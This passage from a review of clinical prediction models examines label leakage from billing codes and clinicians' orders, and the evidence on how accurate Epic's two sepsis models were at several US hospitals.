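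The researchers trained three kinds of model, each with more information than the last. The simplest used demographics such as age, sex and type of insurance. The next added details of the admission, such as whether it was an emergency and the admitting doctor's specialty. The fullest added the hospital's charges up to midnight on the first day. One heart attack patient's charges included an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, aspirin, heparin and a room with heart monitoring. A doctor could guess the diagnosis from this list, even though it contains no test results.

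The opening section gave the fullest model's score for deaths in hospital. The researchers also compared it with published full-record models on two other outcomes:

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

How close the charges model came to the published scores depends on the measure. It covered 78% to 89% of the distance from chance (0.5) to the published score. But in predicting deaths in hospital, it ranked more than twice as many pairs of patients wrongly as the full-record model did, 11 in every 100 compared with 5.

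The comparison is also uneven, mostly to the disadvantage of the charges model. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, that model had only half an hour of charges, whereas the published models had a full 24 hours of data. The developers of the published models used more than 200,000 hours of computing to tune them to two specific hospitals, while Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained theirs in less than a day. But the charges model was trained on far more patients.

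The 0.89 also reflects more than clinicians' judgment. The researchers found that demographics and admission details already captured most of the signal, and some of these, such as age, are not clinical decisions. Some charges come close to measuring the patient's condition directly, since a charge for a ventilator means the patient could not breathe adequately unaided.

In a second experiment, a model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the general model did, even though the general model had learned from far more stays. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that a general model gets much of its accuracy from inferring the doctor's diagnosis, and that the same action can mean different things in different patients. This is plausible, but a specialised model may also predict better because it has only one disease to fit.

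They propose their scores as a minimum that developers should beat before claiming that a model can guide decisions about individual patients. This minimum is useful, but it can't show which information a particular model uses. Suppose two models each flag 80 of the 100 patients who die and 20% of those who survive. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, yet they could differ on as many as 40 of the deaths. A model based on physiology and a model based on charges could likewise have the same AUROC while flagging different patients.

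Record studies therefore support the claim that traces of care, such as test orders and their timing, carry much of the signal that prediction models could use. They don't show that a given deployed model used that signal. Showing that requires testing the model itself, as Kamran and colleagues did when they rescored ESM v1 without the predictions made after treatment had begun. Yang and colleagues caution that even then, neither a ranking of important features nor the removal of one set of inputs can prove how much clinicians' judgment contributed.

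The studies offer even less evidence about why a model failed at another hospital, because that depends on how that hospital differs from the one where the model was trained. Agniel and colleagues pooled their two hospitals, Shi and colleagues had one, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested on stays from the same pool of hospitals they used for training. If anything, a score of 0.89 across 973 hospitals suggests that many clinical actions mean much the same thing at most hospitals.

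### Diagnosis codes assigned after discharge

The first day's charges describe what happened that day, but diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing, cover the whole stay. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and dies days later after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, only the pain would be available to a model. If a researcher gives the model the final list of codes, its input also includes the cardiac arrest.

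Ramadan and colleagues used 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death, to build the codes-only models described in the opening section. These models had AUROCs of about 0.97, higher than those of published models that used many other parts of the same patients' records. The researchers trained on earlier admissions and tested on later ones, but this does not prevent the error because the later admissions also include codes assigned after the fact.

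Some of the codes plainly reveal the outcome. A code for cardiac arrest was associated with about 220 times the odds of death, and one for brain death with about 113 times the odds. The connection is less obvious for other codes, such as superficial injury to the cornea, which was the 17th most important code in one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that staff record such a minor problem only when a patient is stable.

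Ramadan and colleagues then searched for prediction studies based on MIMIC, starting with the most cited per year, and stopped at 100. Of the 92 that predicted an event within the same stay, 37 used that stay's codes. The error is evidently common in prominent research, but the count does not show how much it raised the scores in each of the 37 studies. Some codes, such as those for diabetes, describe conditions that doctors knew about from the start. The review also covers only one family of databases. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies of private hospital data are no better, but say they have no evidence for it.

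Keeping only the codes flagged "present on admission" doesn't fix the problem, because coders add that flag afterwards too. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by when the record system stored each item.

Features other than diagnosis codes can also leak information from after the time of prediction. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that makes its prediction 48 hours into a stay. Its developers had excluded diagnosis codes because nobody could verify that the codes existed by then. They then discovered that an earlier version of the model had received the total length of each intensive care stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. They removed this feature, withdrew their earlier results and replaced them with new ones.

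Checking storage times would catch both errors, but not every leak. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that the usual "no time machine" rule, which bars information from the future, is not enough for clinical models. A comfort care order, like the lactate order in the previous section, does not break that rule, but the staff who wrote it already expected the patient to die.

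*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) deals with such orders by using only the first 48 hours of each intensive care stay. This removes orders near the end of a long stay, but not those doctors write on the first day.

Another remedy is to change the label. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts death at the moment staff disconnect a ventilator, after the family has decided to end treatment. The guide suggests counting contact with palliative care, as well as death, as the outcome. A warning then counts only if it comes before the palliative care team arrives.

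## Evaluations of the first Epic sepsis model

Several hospitals have tested ESM v1, the first version of Epic's sepsis model, on their own patients. One team in Michigan based its test on when clinicians first acted.

### What Epic trained the model to predict

Epic developed ESM v1 from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the types of input the model uses: demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values, medications and procedures. One co-author of the paper worked for Epic. The medications include antibiotics, so the model combines measurements of the patient's body with process features that reflect what doctors already suspected.

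Clinicians' decisions also shaped the label. Tarabichi (2021) explains in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* that Epic counted a patient as septic if the record contained a sepsis diagnosis and either a sepsis-specific order or a completed charting form. Epic wanted the model to warn six hours before that order or form. The diagnoses came from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently, as Karandeep Singh pointed out in the University of Michigan's account of its first evaluation.

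A warning six hours ahead can still come too late to help, because a doctor may order antibiotics well before placing an order specific to sepsis. The antibiotics are also among the model's inputs and may trigger the warning. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised never received the label.

### Michigan's first evaluation

In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published their test of ESM v1 on 38,455 stays at Michigan's academic hospital. Instead of using Epic's label, they counted a patient as septic if the record met either of two official definitions.

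The first definition comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which designed it to count sepsis cases consistently from hospital records. It generally requires a blood culture, at least four days of antimicrobial drugs, and a sign of organ dysfunction around the same time. The second definition follows SEP-1, a measure that the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services uses to judge how well hospitals treat severe sepsis. It requires two signs of systemic inflammation, such as a fever and a fast heart rate, and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. The Michigan team accepted these signs only if the patient also had a diagnosis code for sepsis.

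This label still depends partly on which patients clinicians culture and treat but, unlike Epic's, it does not depend on an order specific to sepsis.

At the alert threshold of 6, the results were as follows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case. If they had re-evaluated patients every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, Healthcare Innovation reported.

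The Michigan team also checked which septic patients had received antibiotics by three hours after onset. The model flagged 183 patients who had not. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% got antibiotics in time. Together with the table, these figures imply that the model flagged about 39% of the patients whom clinicians treated promptly, but only about 21% of those they treated late or not at all. This difference could arise because clinicians' actions raised the scores, or because some patients were so obviously ill that doctors treated them promptly and the model flagged them.

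Accounts differ on which scores the researchers excluded. The University of Michigan says they removed scores from patients whom the model flagged after a clinician had intervened. Kamran and colleagues, whose team also included Singh, say the study used the scores from before each patient met the sepsis definition, whether or not a clinician had acted, and excluded stays in which the model's alerts could have reached staff.

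The second account fits the numbers better. When Kamran and colleagues included all scores from before patients met the sepsis definition, the AUROC was 0.62, almost the same as the 0.63 reported in 2021. When they also excluded scores that followed clinicians' first actions, it fell to 0.47. Those actions therefore probably raised the 2021 figure too.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions. A spokesperson told *Wired* that the model had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which produces more false positives. Low thresholds do have that effect, but Michigan's was within the range Epic recommended, and raising it could only have increased the number of missed cases. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUROC.

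Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The study compared the periods before and after the alerts went live. Tarabichi warns that such comparisons are weak evidence, partly because recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over time anyway, perhaps as standards change and hospitals diagnose more cases.

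### Scores from before clinicians acted

To test whether ESM v1 gave clinicians new information, Kamran and colleagues re-evaluated it, excluding predictions made after clinicians began to act. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, which covers the entire earlier study period. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of these stays (4.9%), again using a combination of the CDC and SEP-1 definitions.

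The researchers first worked out when each septic patient met the criteria. For SEP-1, this was when the patient had shown both the inflammation and the organ dysfunction, and for the CDC definition, it was when the patient's record first met that definition. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours.

The researchers then looked for orders for a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or intravenous fluids, which they used as proxies for staff recognizing sepsis. In 84.8% of the septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The lactate test was the first proxy in 47.1% of stays, antibiotics in 23.7% and blood cultures in 20.0%. Orders for these three typically came 43 to 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, but for a quarter of the patients who received antibiotics, the order came more than 11 hours before.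 The study excluded patients who arrived with sepsis or were treated before staff took any vital signs, because the model had no chance to warn about them.

Finally, the researchers took the highest score in each stay, using three different windows:

| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
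| Only those before the criteria and the first recognition proxy | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, a patient with an alert was about as likely to develop sepsis as a patient picked at random. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.46 to 0.48, so the model did slightly worse than chance.

Kamran and colleagues conclude that most of the model's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it came from predictions made after clinicians had recognised sepsis. The headline of the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) went further and suggested that the model "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions". The timing alone does not show this, because a model that used only temperature and blood pressure would also do best late in the illness, when patients are sickest and doctors have usually recognised it.

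### Other reasons for the fall to 0.47

Kamran and colleagues tested the headline's explanation, reliance on orders, by building a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before the first recognition proxy. Losing information about orders can't explain that drop of 0.09, because the comparison model never used orders. ESM v1's AUROC fell by 0.15 between the same two windows. If the other causes affected both models equally, reliance on orders would account for only the remaining 0.06.

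That assumption may not hold. ESM v1 also uses laboratory results, which do not exist until someone orders the tests, so it lost more information about the patient's body than the comparison model did. But the comparison model may have partly reflected clinicians' suspicions too, since a nursing score can reflect a nurse's concern. The 0.06 is therefore a rough estimate of how much ESM v1 relied on orders, and it could be too high or too low.

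Another possible cause is that there is less data early in a stay. Septic patients' records contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when the first proxy appeared, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues divided the septic stays into five groups by the number of orders available at the first proxy. ESM v1 did worse before the proxy than before the criteria in every group, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the gap was smaller in the groups with more data, which suggests that a lack of data contributed.

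The use of the highest score in each stay also matters, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Imagine a program that ignores the patient and issues an independent random number every 20 minutes, as often as ESM v1 did in this study. If a septic patient has *m* scores and another patient has *n*, the septic patient has the higher maximum with probability

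*m* / (*m* + *n*)

A septic patient who meets the criteria after the median of 5 hours has 15 scores by then, while a patient without sepsis who goes home after the median of 86 hours has 258. The random program's AUROC for such pairs is 15 / 273, or about 0.05. If the evaluation counts the septic patient's whole stay, with a median of 268 hours and so 804 scores, the same random scoring gives an AUROC of 804 / 1,062, or about 0.76.

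The effect on ESM v1 must be much smaller, because a patient's consecutive scores are similar. But its direction matches the real results. It raises the AUROC when the evaluation includes the long stays of septic patients, and lowers it when their windows are short. It could also explain how a model with some ability to detect sepsis had an AUROC slightly below 0.5.

How much this affected the 0.47 depends on when the researchers stopped counting scores for patients without sepsis. If they stopped at the first lactate, culture, antibiotic or fluid order, the windows became shorter for many patients in both groups. If they counted scores until discharge, only the septic patients' windows became shorter. The paper's main text does not make clear which they did. Because the comparison model was tested on the same windows, the difference between the two models' results is better evidence about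 orders than the 0.47 alone.

Kamran and colleagues suspect that using antibiotics as an input caused much of the poor performance. Their results for each type of order don't clearly support this. The AUROC was 0.55 when they used only scores from before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids), and 0.49 when they used only scores from before the first diagnostic order (lactate or blood culture). When they tested the four types of order individually, excluding scores after the first blood culture order lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.53, and excluding scores after the first fluid order lowered it the least, to 0.61. The model may have been responding to test orders, or to something that happened around the same time. But diagnostic orders also tend to come earlier, so excluding everything after them leaves the model with less time and less data. The fluid cutoff may have had little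 effect because only 29% of septic patients had an order for fluids.

The proxies are imperfect because doctors also order lactate tests for reasons other than sepsis and give antibiotics before surgery and for minor infections. When an order did not reflect a suspicion of sepsis, the method may have discarded useful warnings, which would make the 0.47 an underestimate of the model's performance.

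Kamran and colleagues used the scores that ESM v1 had already produced in routine care. Their study is good evidence that the model gave Michigan's clinicians little or no useful ranking of patients before they began to act, but weaker evidence that the model depended on the clinicians' actions. A more direct test of that dependence would recalculate the scores for the same patients and prediction times without the information about orders.

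### Results at other hospitals

Bennett and colleagues tested ESM v1 on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017, with diagnosis codes as the label. The model had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early warning score the hospitals were using. In septic patients, however, its score reached the threshold of 5 a median of 7 hours after staff drew blood for the first lactate test.

Part of that delay occurred because these hospitals did not run the model in their emergency departments. Patients received their first score a median of 7 hours after admission, and doctors had probably tested many of them by then. The delay is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model's scores follow doctors' decisions.

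A later study at five hospitals in another US health system found that clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the model's score crossed thresholds of 8 to 10, according to EHRIntelligence, a publication on health records. At these thresholds, the model was more specific than two simpler scores that count signs of inflammation or organ failure, but it missed more cases and was slower. Some of this delay comes from the choice of threshold, since a rising score takes longer to reach 10 than 5.

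*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered two county emergency departments in Houston, which recorded 145,885 encounters during 2023. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, required orders for a blood culture and antibiotics, and dated onset from a rise of at least two points in a standard organ failure score.

Over the whole encounter, the alerts caught 41% of sepsis cases, and 31% of the alerted patients had sepsis. When the researchers counted an alert as correct only if sepsis began within the next six hours, the positive predictive value fell to 7.6%. The reported sensitivity for this window, 14.7%, leaves out 1,703 septic patients whose alerts came at other times. With those patients included, the alerts gave a timely warning in 550 of 5,433 cases, or about 10%.

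The median lead time was zero, and half of the alerts for septic patients came after onset. Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that the alerts gave physicians little help. Their study can't show whether this was because the model copied clinicians. An alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so the score may have reached 6 earlier. Staff also saw the alerts throughout the study and may have responded by ordering the cultures and antibiotics that the sepsis label required, which would make the alerts seem more accurate than they were.

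These studies used different labels, so it is hard to tell how much the hospitals themselves mattered. A 2023 study by Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in one analysis, using more than 800,000 encounters. ESM v1 did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model may be most useful at hospitals with fewer severe cases.

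This explanation could hold even if the model had not learned a shortcut. If many patients without sepsis have a fast heart rate and failing kidneys, a model that relies entirely on physiology will also rank patients less accurately. But nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of patients' illnesses from those of testing and treatment habits. A cancer centre, for example, may both treat sicker patients and order more blood cultures.

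### The MetroHealth trial

Accuracy studies also can't show whether patients benefit when clinicians see the alerts. MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, tested this in its emergency department between August and December 2019.

Before the trial, Tarabichi and his colleagues ran the model silently for nine months. At a threshold of 5, it flagged 89.5% of the patients with suspected infection who went on to die or spend three days in intensive care, with a specificity of 68.4%. Every patient in this test had a culture and received antibiotics, so the test measured whether the model could identify the most serious cases among patients whom doctors treated for a suspected infection, not whether it could find patients whom doctors had overlooked. The alert came before antibiotics in 53.6% of cases, which the team saw as a chance to speed up treatment.

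*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial's results. When a patient's score crossed the threshold, the system either showed emergency staff a flag and notified a pharmacist, or recorded the alert without showing it. The last digit of an internal patient number determined which.

| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) | *p* |
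|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Deaths in hospital | 4.6% | 8.0% | 0.086 |

Patients whose alert was visible got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The difference in deaths could be due to chance. The share of patients who received antibiotics was similar in both groups, so the alerts did not seem to cause extra prescribing.

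This result is consistent with the Michigan studies. In MetroHealth's trial, the model was part of a system that also called in a pharmacist, who may have caused much of the improvement. Once a doctor had ordered antibiotics, the median wait for the drug was 0.4 hours with a visible alert and 0.7 hours without one. A model that flagged only patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis could still shorten this wait, because the pharmacist would not otherwise have known about them.

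However, visible alerts shortened the median time from the alert to the antibiotic order from 1.4 hours to 0.6. Among patients whose score came first, apparently meaning before antibiotics, the median time to treatment was 2.7 hours with a visible alert and 3.6 hours with a hidden one. Some alerts therefore seem to have reached staff in time to influence a decision. These results do not prove that the model detected the illness before the doctor did, because a doctor who already suspected an infection may have acted sooner when the alert appeared.

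Tarabichi argues that earlier studies judged the model in isolation, whereas MetroHealth measured how much it helped clinicians. That is a good reason to prefer trials when deciding whether to use a model. But the model may not speed up treatment in hospitals that have not organised a response to its alerts. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

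### A changed label, a changed hospital, or process features

Epic's AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 came from evaluations that used different hospitals, definitions of sepsis and rules for dating its onset. Kamran and colleagues' later study at Michigan helps separate these differences. With Michigan patients and a stricter definition than Epic's, ESM v1 still reached 0.87 when they counted every score until discharge, but only 0.62 when they excluded scores from after onset. Neither the new hospital nor the stricter definition was therefore enough to prevent a high AUROC. The gap between Epic's and Michigan's results most likely arose because Epic dated sepsis later, from clinicians' orders, and so counted scores that Michigan excluded.

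This conclusion needs some caution because the 0.87 may be high partly because septic patients stay longer. The definition of sepsis can also affect measured performance on its own. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to 198,494 encounters and found that one locally trained model's performance varied substantially between them.

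The evidence for a hospital effect is less direct. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that an editorial published with the 2021 study suggested the model had worked at the health systems that presented earlier results with Epic but had not transferred to Michigan. But ESM v1 had an AUROC of 0.73 in Colorado and 0.83 at Prisma Health, and both evaluations used diagnosis codes, as Epic had. The model thus lost little accuracy at new hospitals when the label stayed similar. Billing codes do not record when sepsis began, however, so an evaluation that relies on them alone cannot exclude scores that came after onset. The nine-hospital study shows that performance varied between hospitals but links the variation to how ill the patients were.

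Reliance on process features is a plausible third explanation, and it overlaps with the first. If the label dates sepsis from a clinician's order, the model learns to rely on features that tend to appear shortly before that order, which probably include lactate tests and antibiotics. ESM v1 included antibiotics among its inputs. It also lost more accuracy than the comparison model when Kamran and colleagues excluded the scores that followed clinicians' first actions. Both facts fit the claim that the model learned from clinicians' suspicions, but neither shows how much of its accuracy came from those suspicions.

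Even if a model's label did not depend on when clinicians ordered sepsis treatment, the model could still learn from their orders. In Michigan, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of septic stays, so a model trained to predict those criteria could use the orders to reduce its error.

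## Evaluations of the redesigned Epic sepsis model

Epic began work on ESM v2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan team published its evaluation of ESM v1, and released the new version to customers in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Three evaluations from 2026 show that ESM v2 is more accurate than ESM v1, but Epic changed so much at once that it is hard to say why.

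### What Epic changed and what it kept

| | ESM v1 | ESM v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Penalized logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
| Label | A sepsis diagnosis plus a sepsis-specific order or form | Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition |
| Training data | Three health systems, with the same weights for every customer | Three health systems, then optionally the customer's own patients |
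| Inputs | Demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values, medications, procedures | Age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory values, nursing assessments, medication administration, procedures, prior use of care |

It is less clear whether ESM v2 still uses antibiotics. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* indicated that Epic was reducing, but not necessarily eliminating, the model's reliance on clinicians' antibiotic orders. Wong and colleagues suggest that antibiotics may have contributed to ESM v1's poor results and write that ESM v2 addressed earlier methodological concerns, but they don't say that Epic removed antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues still list medication administration and procedures among the inputs. ESM v2 may ignore antibiotics altogether, or it may use the record of a dose instead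 of the order, which would still reveal the doctor's suspicion, though a little later.

The new type of model also handles missing values differently. Dutta and colleagues report that ESM v2 does not fill in missing inputs, except for oxygen delivery. A decision tree can use the absence of a lactate result to make predictions, so the model could learn from a missing test even if Epic removed every order from its inputs. Nobody has published a measurement of how much it does this.

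### How clinicians' actions define Sepsis-3

Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if organ dysfunction and a suspected infection occur at around the same time. Organ dysfunction means a rise of at least two points on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades six organ systems using measurements such as creatinine and bilirubin. Researchers who work from hospital records infer that an infection was suspected from a culture and antibiotics. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* gives the usual time limits: if the antibiotics come first, the culture must follow within 24 hours, and if the culture comes first, the antibiotics must follow within 72 hours.

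With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the label is a product:

sepsis = suspected infection × organ dysfunction

The first factor records only what clinicians did, so the label is 0 for any patient they did not culture. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) treats this as biased labelling. There is no easy substitute because sepsis has no gold-standard test, as *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* explains.

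Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, measured how much the first factor can dominate. They fitted a model that adds up one curve per feature to records from 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany. When the model used the SOFA score, white cell count and three other measurements, its fit to the Sepsis-3 labels was 6%. Adding "suspected infection" raised the fit to 98%, and the other features stopped contributing.

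Even the SOFA score became redundant, because almost everyone in that unit had failing organs. Only 522 of the 28,122 observations with a suspected infection had a SOFA score below 2, so the label nearly matched the doctors' suspicion. The effect should be weaker in an emergency department, where many patients with an infection have healthy organs. The experiment also reconstructed patients' current status rather than forecasting it, but it still shows why an input that closely tracks cultures or antibiotics is risky in a model trained on Sepsis-3.

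Measurements of the body can cause a similar problem when they are part of the outcome's definition. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the liver component of SOFA, which depends only on bilirubin. When they withheld bilirubin at test time, the network predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, because it had learned the scoring rule and little else about liver failure.

Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, had already called such labels circular. They proposed asking attending physicians every day whether each patient had sepsis, which would cover patients whom nobody had cultured. A review, *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, points out that the method gives one label a day instead of one an hour and can't guarantee that doctors define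 sepsis consistently.

The onset time is another difficulty. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Eight cases is few, but the result suggests that many doctors may already have treated the patient by the time a warning comes two or three hours before onset.

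### Both versions on the same patients

Wong and colleagues tested ESM v2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model on their own past patients. The researchers took scores from before each patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria and evaluated them once per encounter.

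| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median stay of patients without sepsis, in days | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

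ESM v1 was still running silently, so the researchers could score both versions on the same patients. ESM v1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. ESM v2 did better at every site and every threshold.

Performance varied about as much between hospitals as between versions. ESM v1 reached 0.84 at its best site, slightly above ESM v2's 0.82 at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital, and that complex patients at specialist centres are harder to rank by risk. The lengths of stay are consistent with this explanation. At Emory and MetroHealth, the typical patient without sepsis left within about five hours, and many of these patients were probably easy to identify as low-risk.

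Dutta and colleagues show how much such patients can raise an AUROC. They ran a locally trained ESM v2 silently at the nine hospitals of Boston-based Mass General Brigham, where 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The 0.75 is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its inpatients.

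The design of the direct comparison also favours ESM v2 in two ways. It used Sepsis-3 as the label, which Epic had trained ESM v2, but not ESM v1, to predict. Staff could also see ESM v2's alerts but not ESM v1's. As in the Houston study, visible alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the label requires. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated accuracy, though the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model went live. Staff saw no alerts in the silent tests, so their reactions can't explain the 0.89 that Dutta and colleagues reported.

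### Patients without an early blood count

The AUROCs from all four health systems exclude some patients who arrived with sepsis. Epic advises against using ESM v2's scores in the first hour if there is no complete blood count, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore discarded them, which also excluded every patient who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a complete blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% at OHSU, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

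If the excluded patients count as misses, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only 42% of all cases at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699) and 54% at Emory. This scoring is harsh, since the excluded patients were septic almost on arrival and no model could have given much notice. But the difference between the two hospitals partly reflects how quickly each one draws and processes blood, so the same model could catch different shares of cases at two hospitals with identical patients.

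An early blood count is also a process feature. In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (2023), Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues studied emergency patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, in a sample chosen to include many sepsis cases. In their training data, staff had sent a white cell count within an hour for 78% of patients with sepsis and 49% of those without. Staff never measured lactate in 51% of patients without sepsis and 1% of those with it, so knowing only whether somebody measured lactate would give an AUROC of about 0.75.

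Prasad and colleagues warn of an "awareness deadlock", in which a doctor who does not suspect sepsis orders no tests, the model gives a low score because the results are missing, and the low score reassures the doctor. They cite an earlier emergency department model whose developers had replaced missing values with −9,999, so a missing lactate test counted as an impossibly healthy result. Withholding ESM v2's first-hour scores avoids false reassurance during that hour but leaves the patient without a warning.

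To avoid the deadlock, the researchers built a model from age, sex and vital signs that staff record for nearly everyone at triage. Its AUROC was 0.77 on held-out patients and 0.74 to 0.79 at four hospitals in a later period. Adding a yes-or-no entry for major illnesses and three questions for staff to answer raised the range to 0.78 to 0.83. These figures are lower than most of ESM v2's, although the samples are too different for a direct comparison. Unlike ESM v2, the model can make predictions before anyone orders a test.

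### Scores from before clinicians' orders

Wong and colleagues tested the redesigned model using only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, as Kamran and colleagues had done with ESM v1. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among patients whom the model correctly flagged, the median time from the flag to that first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

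At Michigan, this gives ESM v2 an AUROC of 0.80, compared with the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found for ESM v1. Some of that difference comes from the length of patients' stays. The median stay without sepsis was 86 hours in the earlier study and about 17 in the newer one. The random-number program from the previous section, which scored about 0.05 with the earlier windows, would score about 0.34 with a median onset of 8.7 hours and a stay of 17 hours. Wong and colleagues provide better evidence of a real improvement, because they compared both versions on the same patients and found that ESM v1 also did worse than ESM v2 before recognition.

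In a similar check, Dutta and colleagues found no fall in the AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before cultures or intravenous antibiotics. This result is less informative than it looks because they had dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the qualifying culture or antibiotics, so their main analysis already excluded most scores that came after those orders. Consistent with this explanation, the AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1, whose onset does not depend on those orders.

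Lactate orders are not used to determine when Sepsis-3 began, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when scores were cut off at the first lactate order. Performance did not degrade significantly with cutoffs at cultures or antibiotics, but the lactate result contradicts Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition under any definition.

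The fall does not prove that ESM v2 copied the lactate orders, either. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. It should have fallen too if the model had simply lost useful information. The cutoff probably also changed which patients or scores the analysis compared. For example, it may have removed high scores from patients without sepsis who had a lactate test, while keeping those from septic patients without an early test. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, a lactate cutoff lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02.

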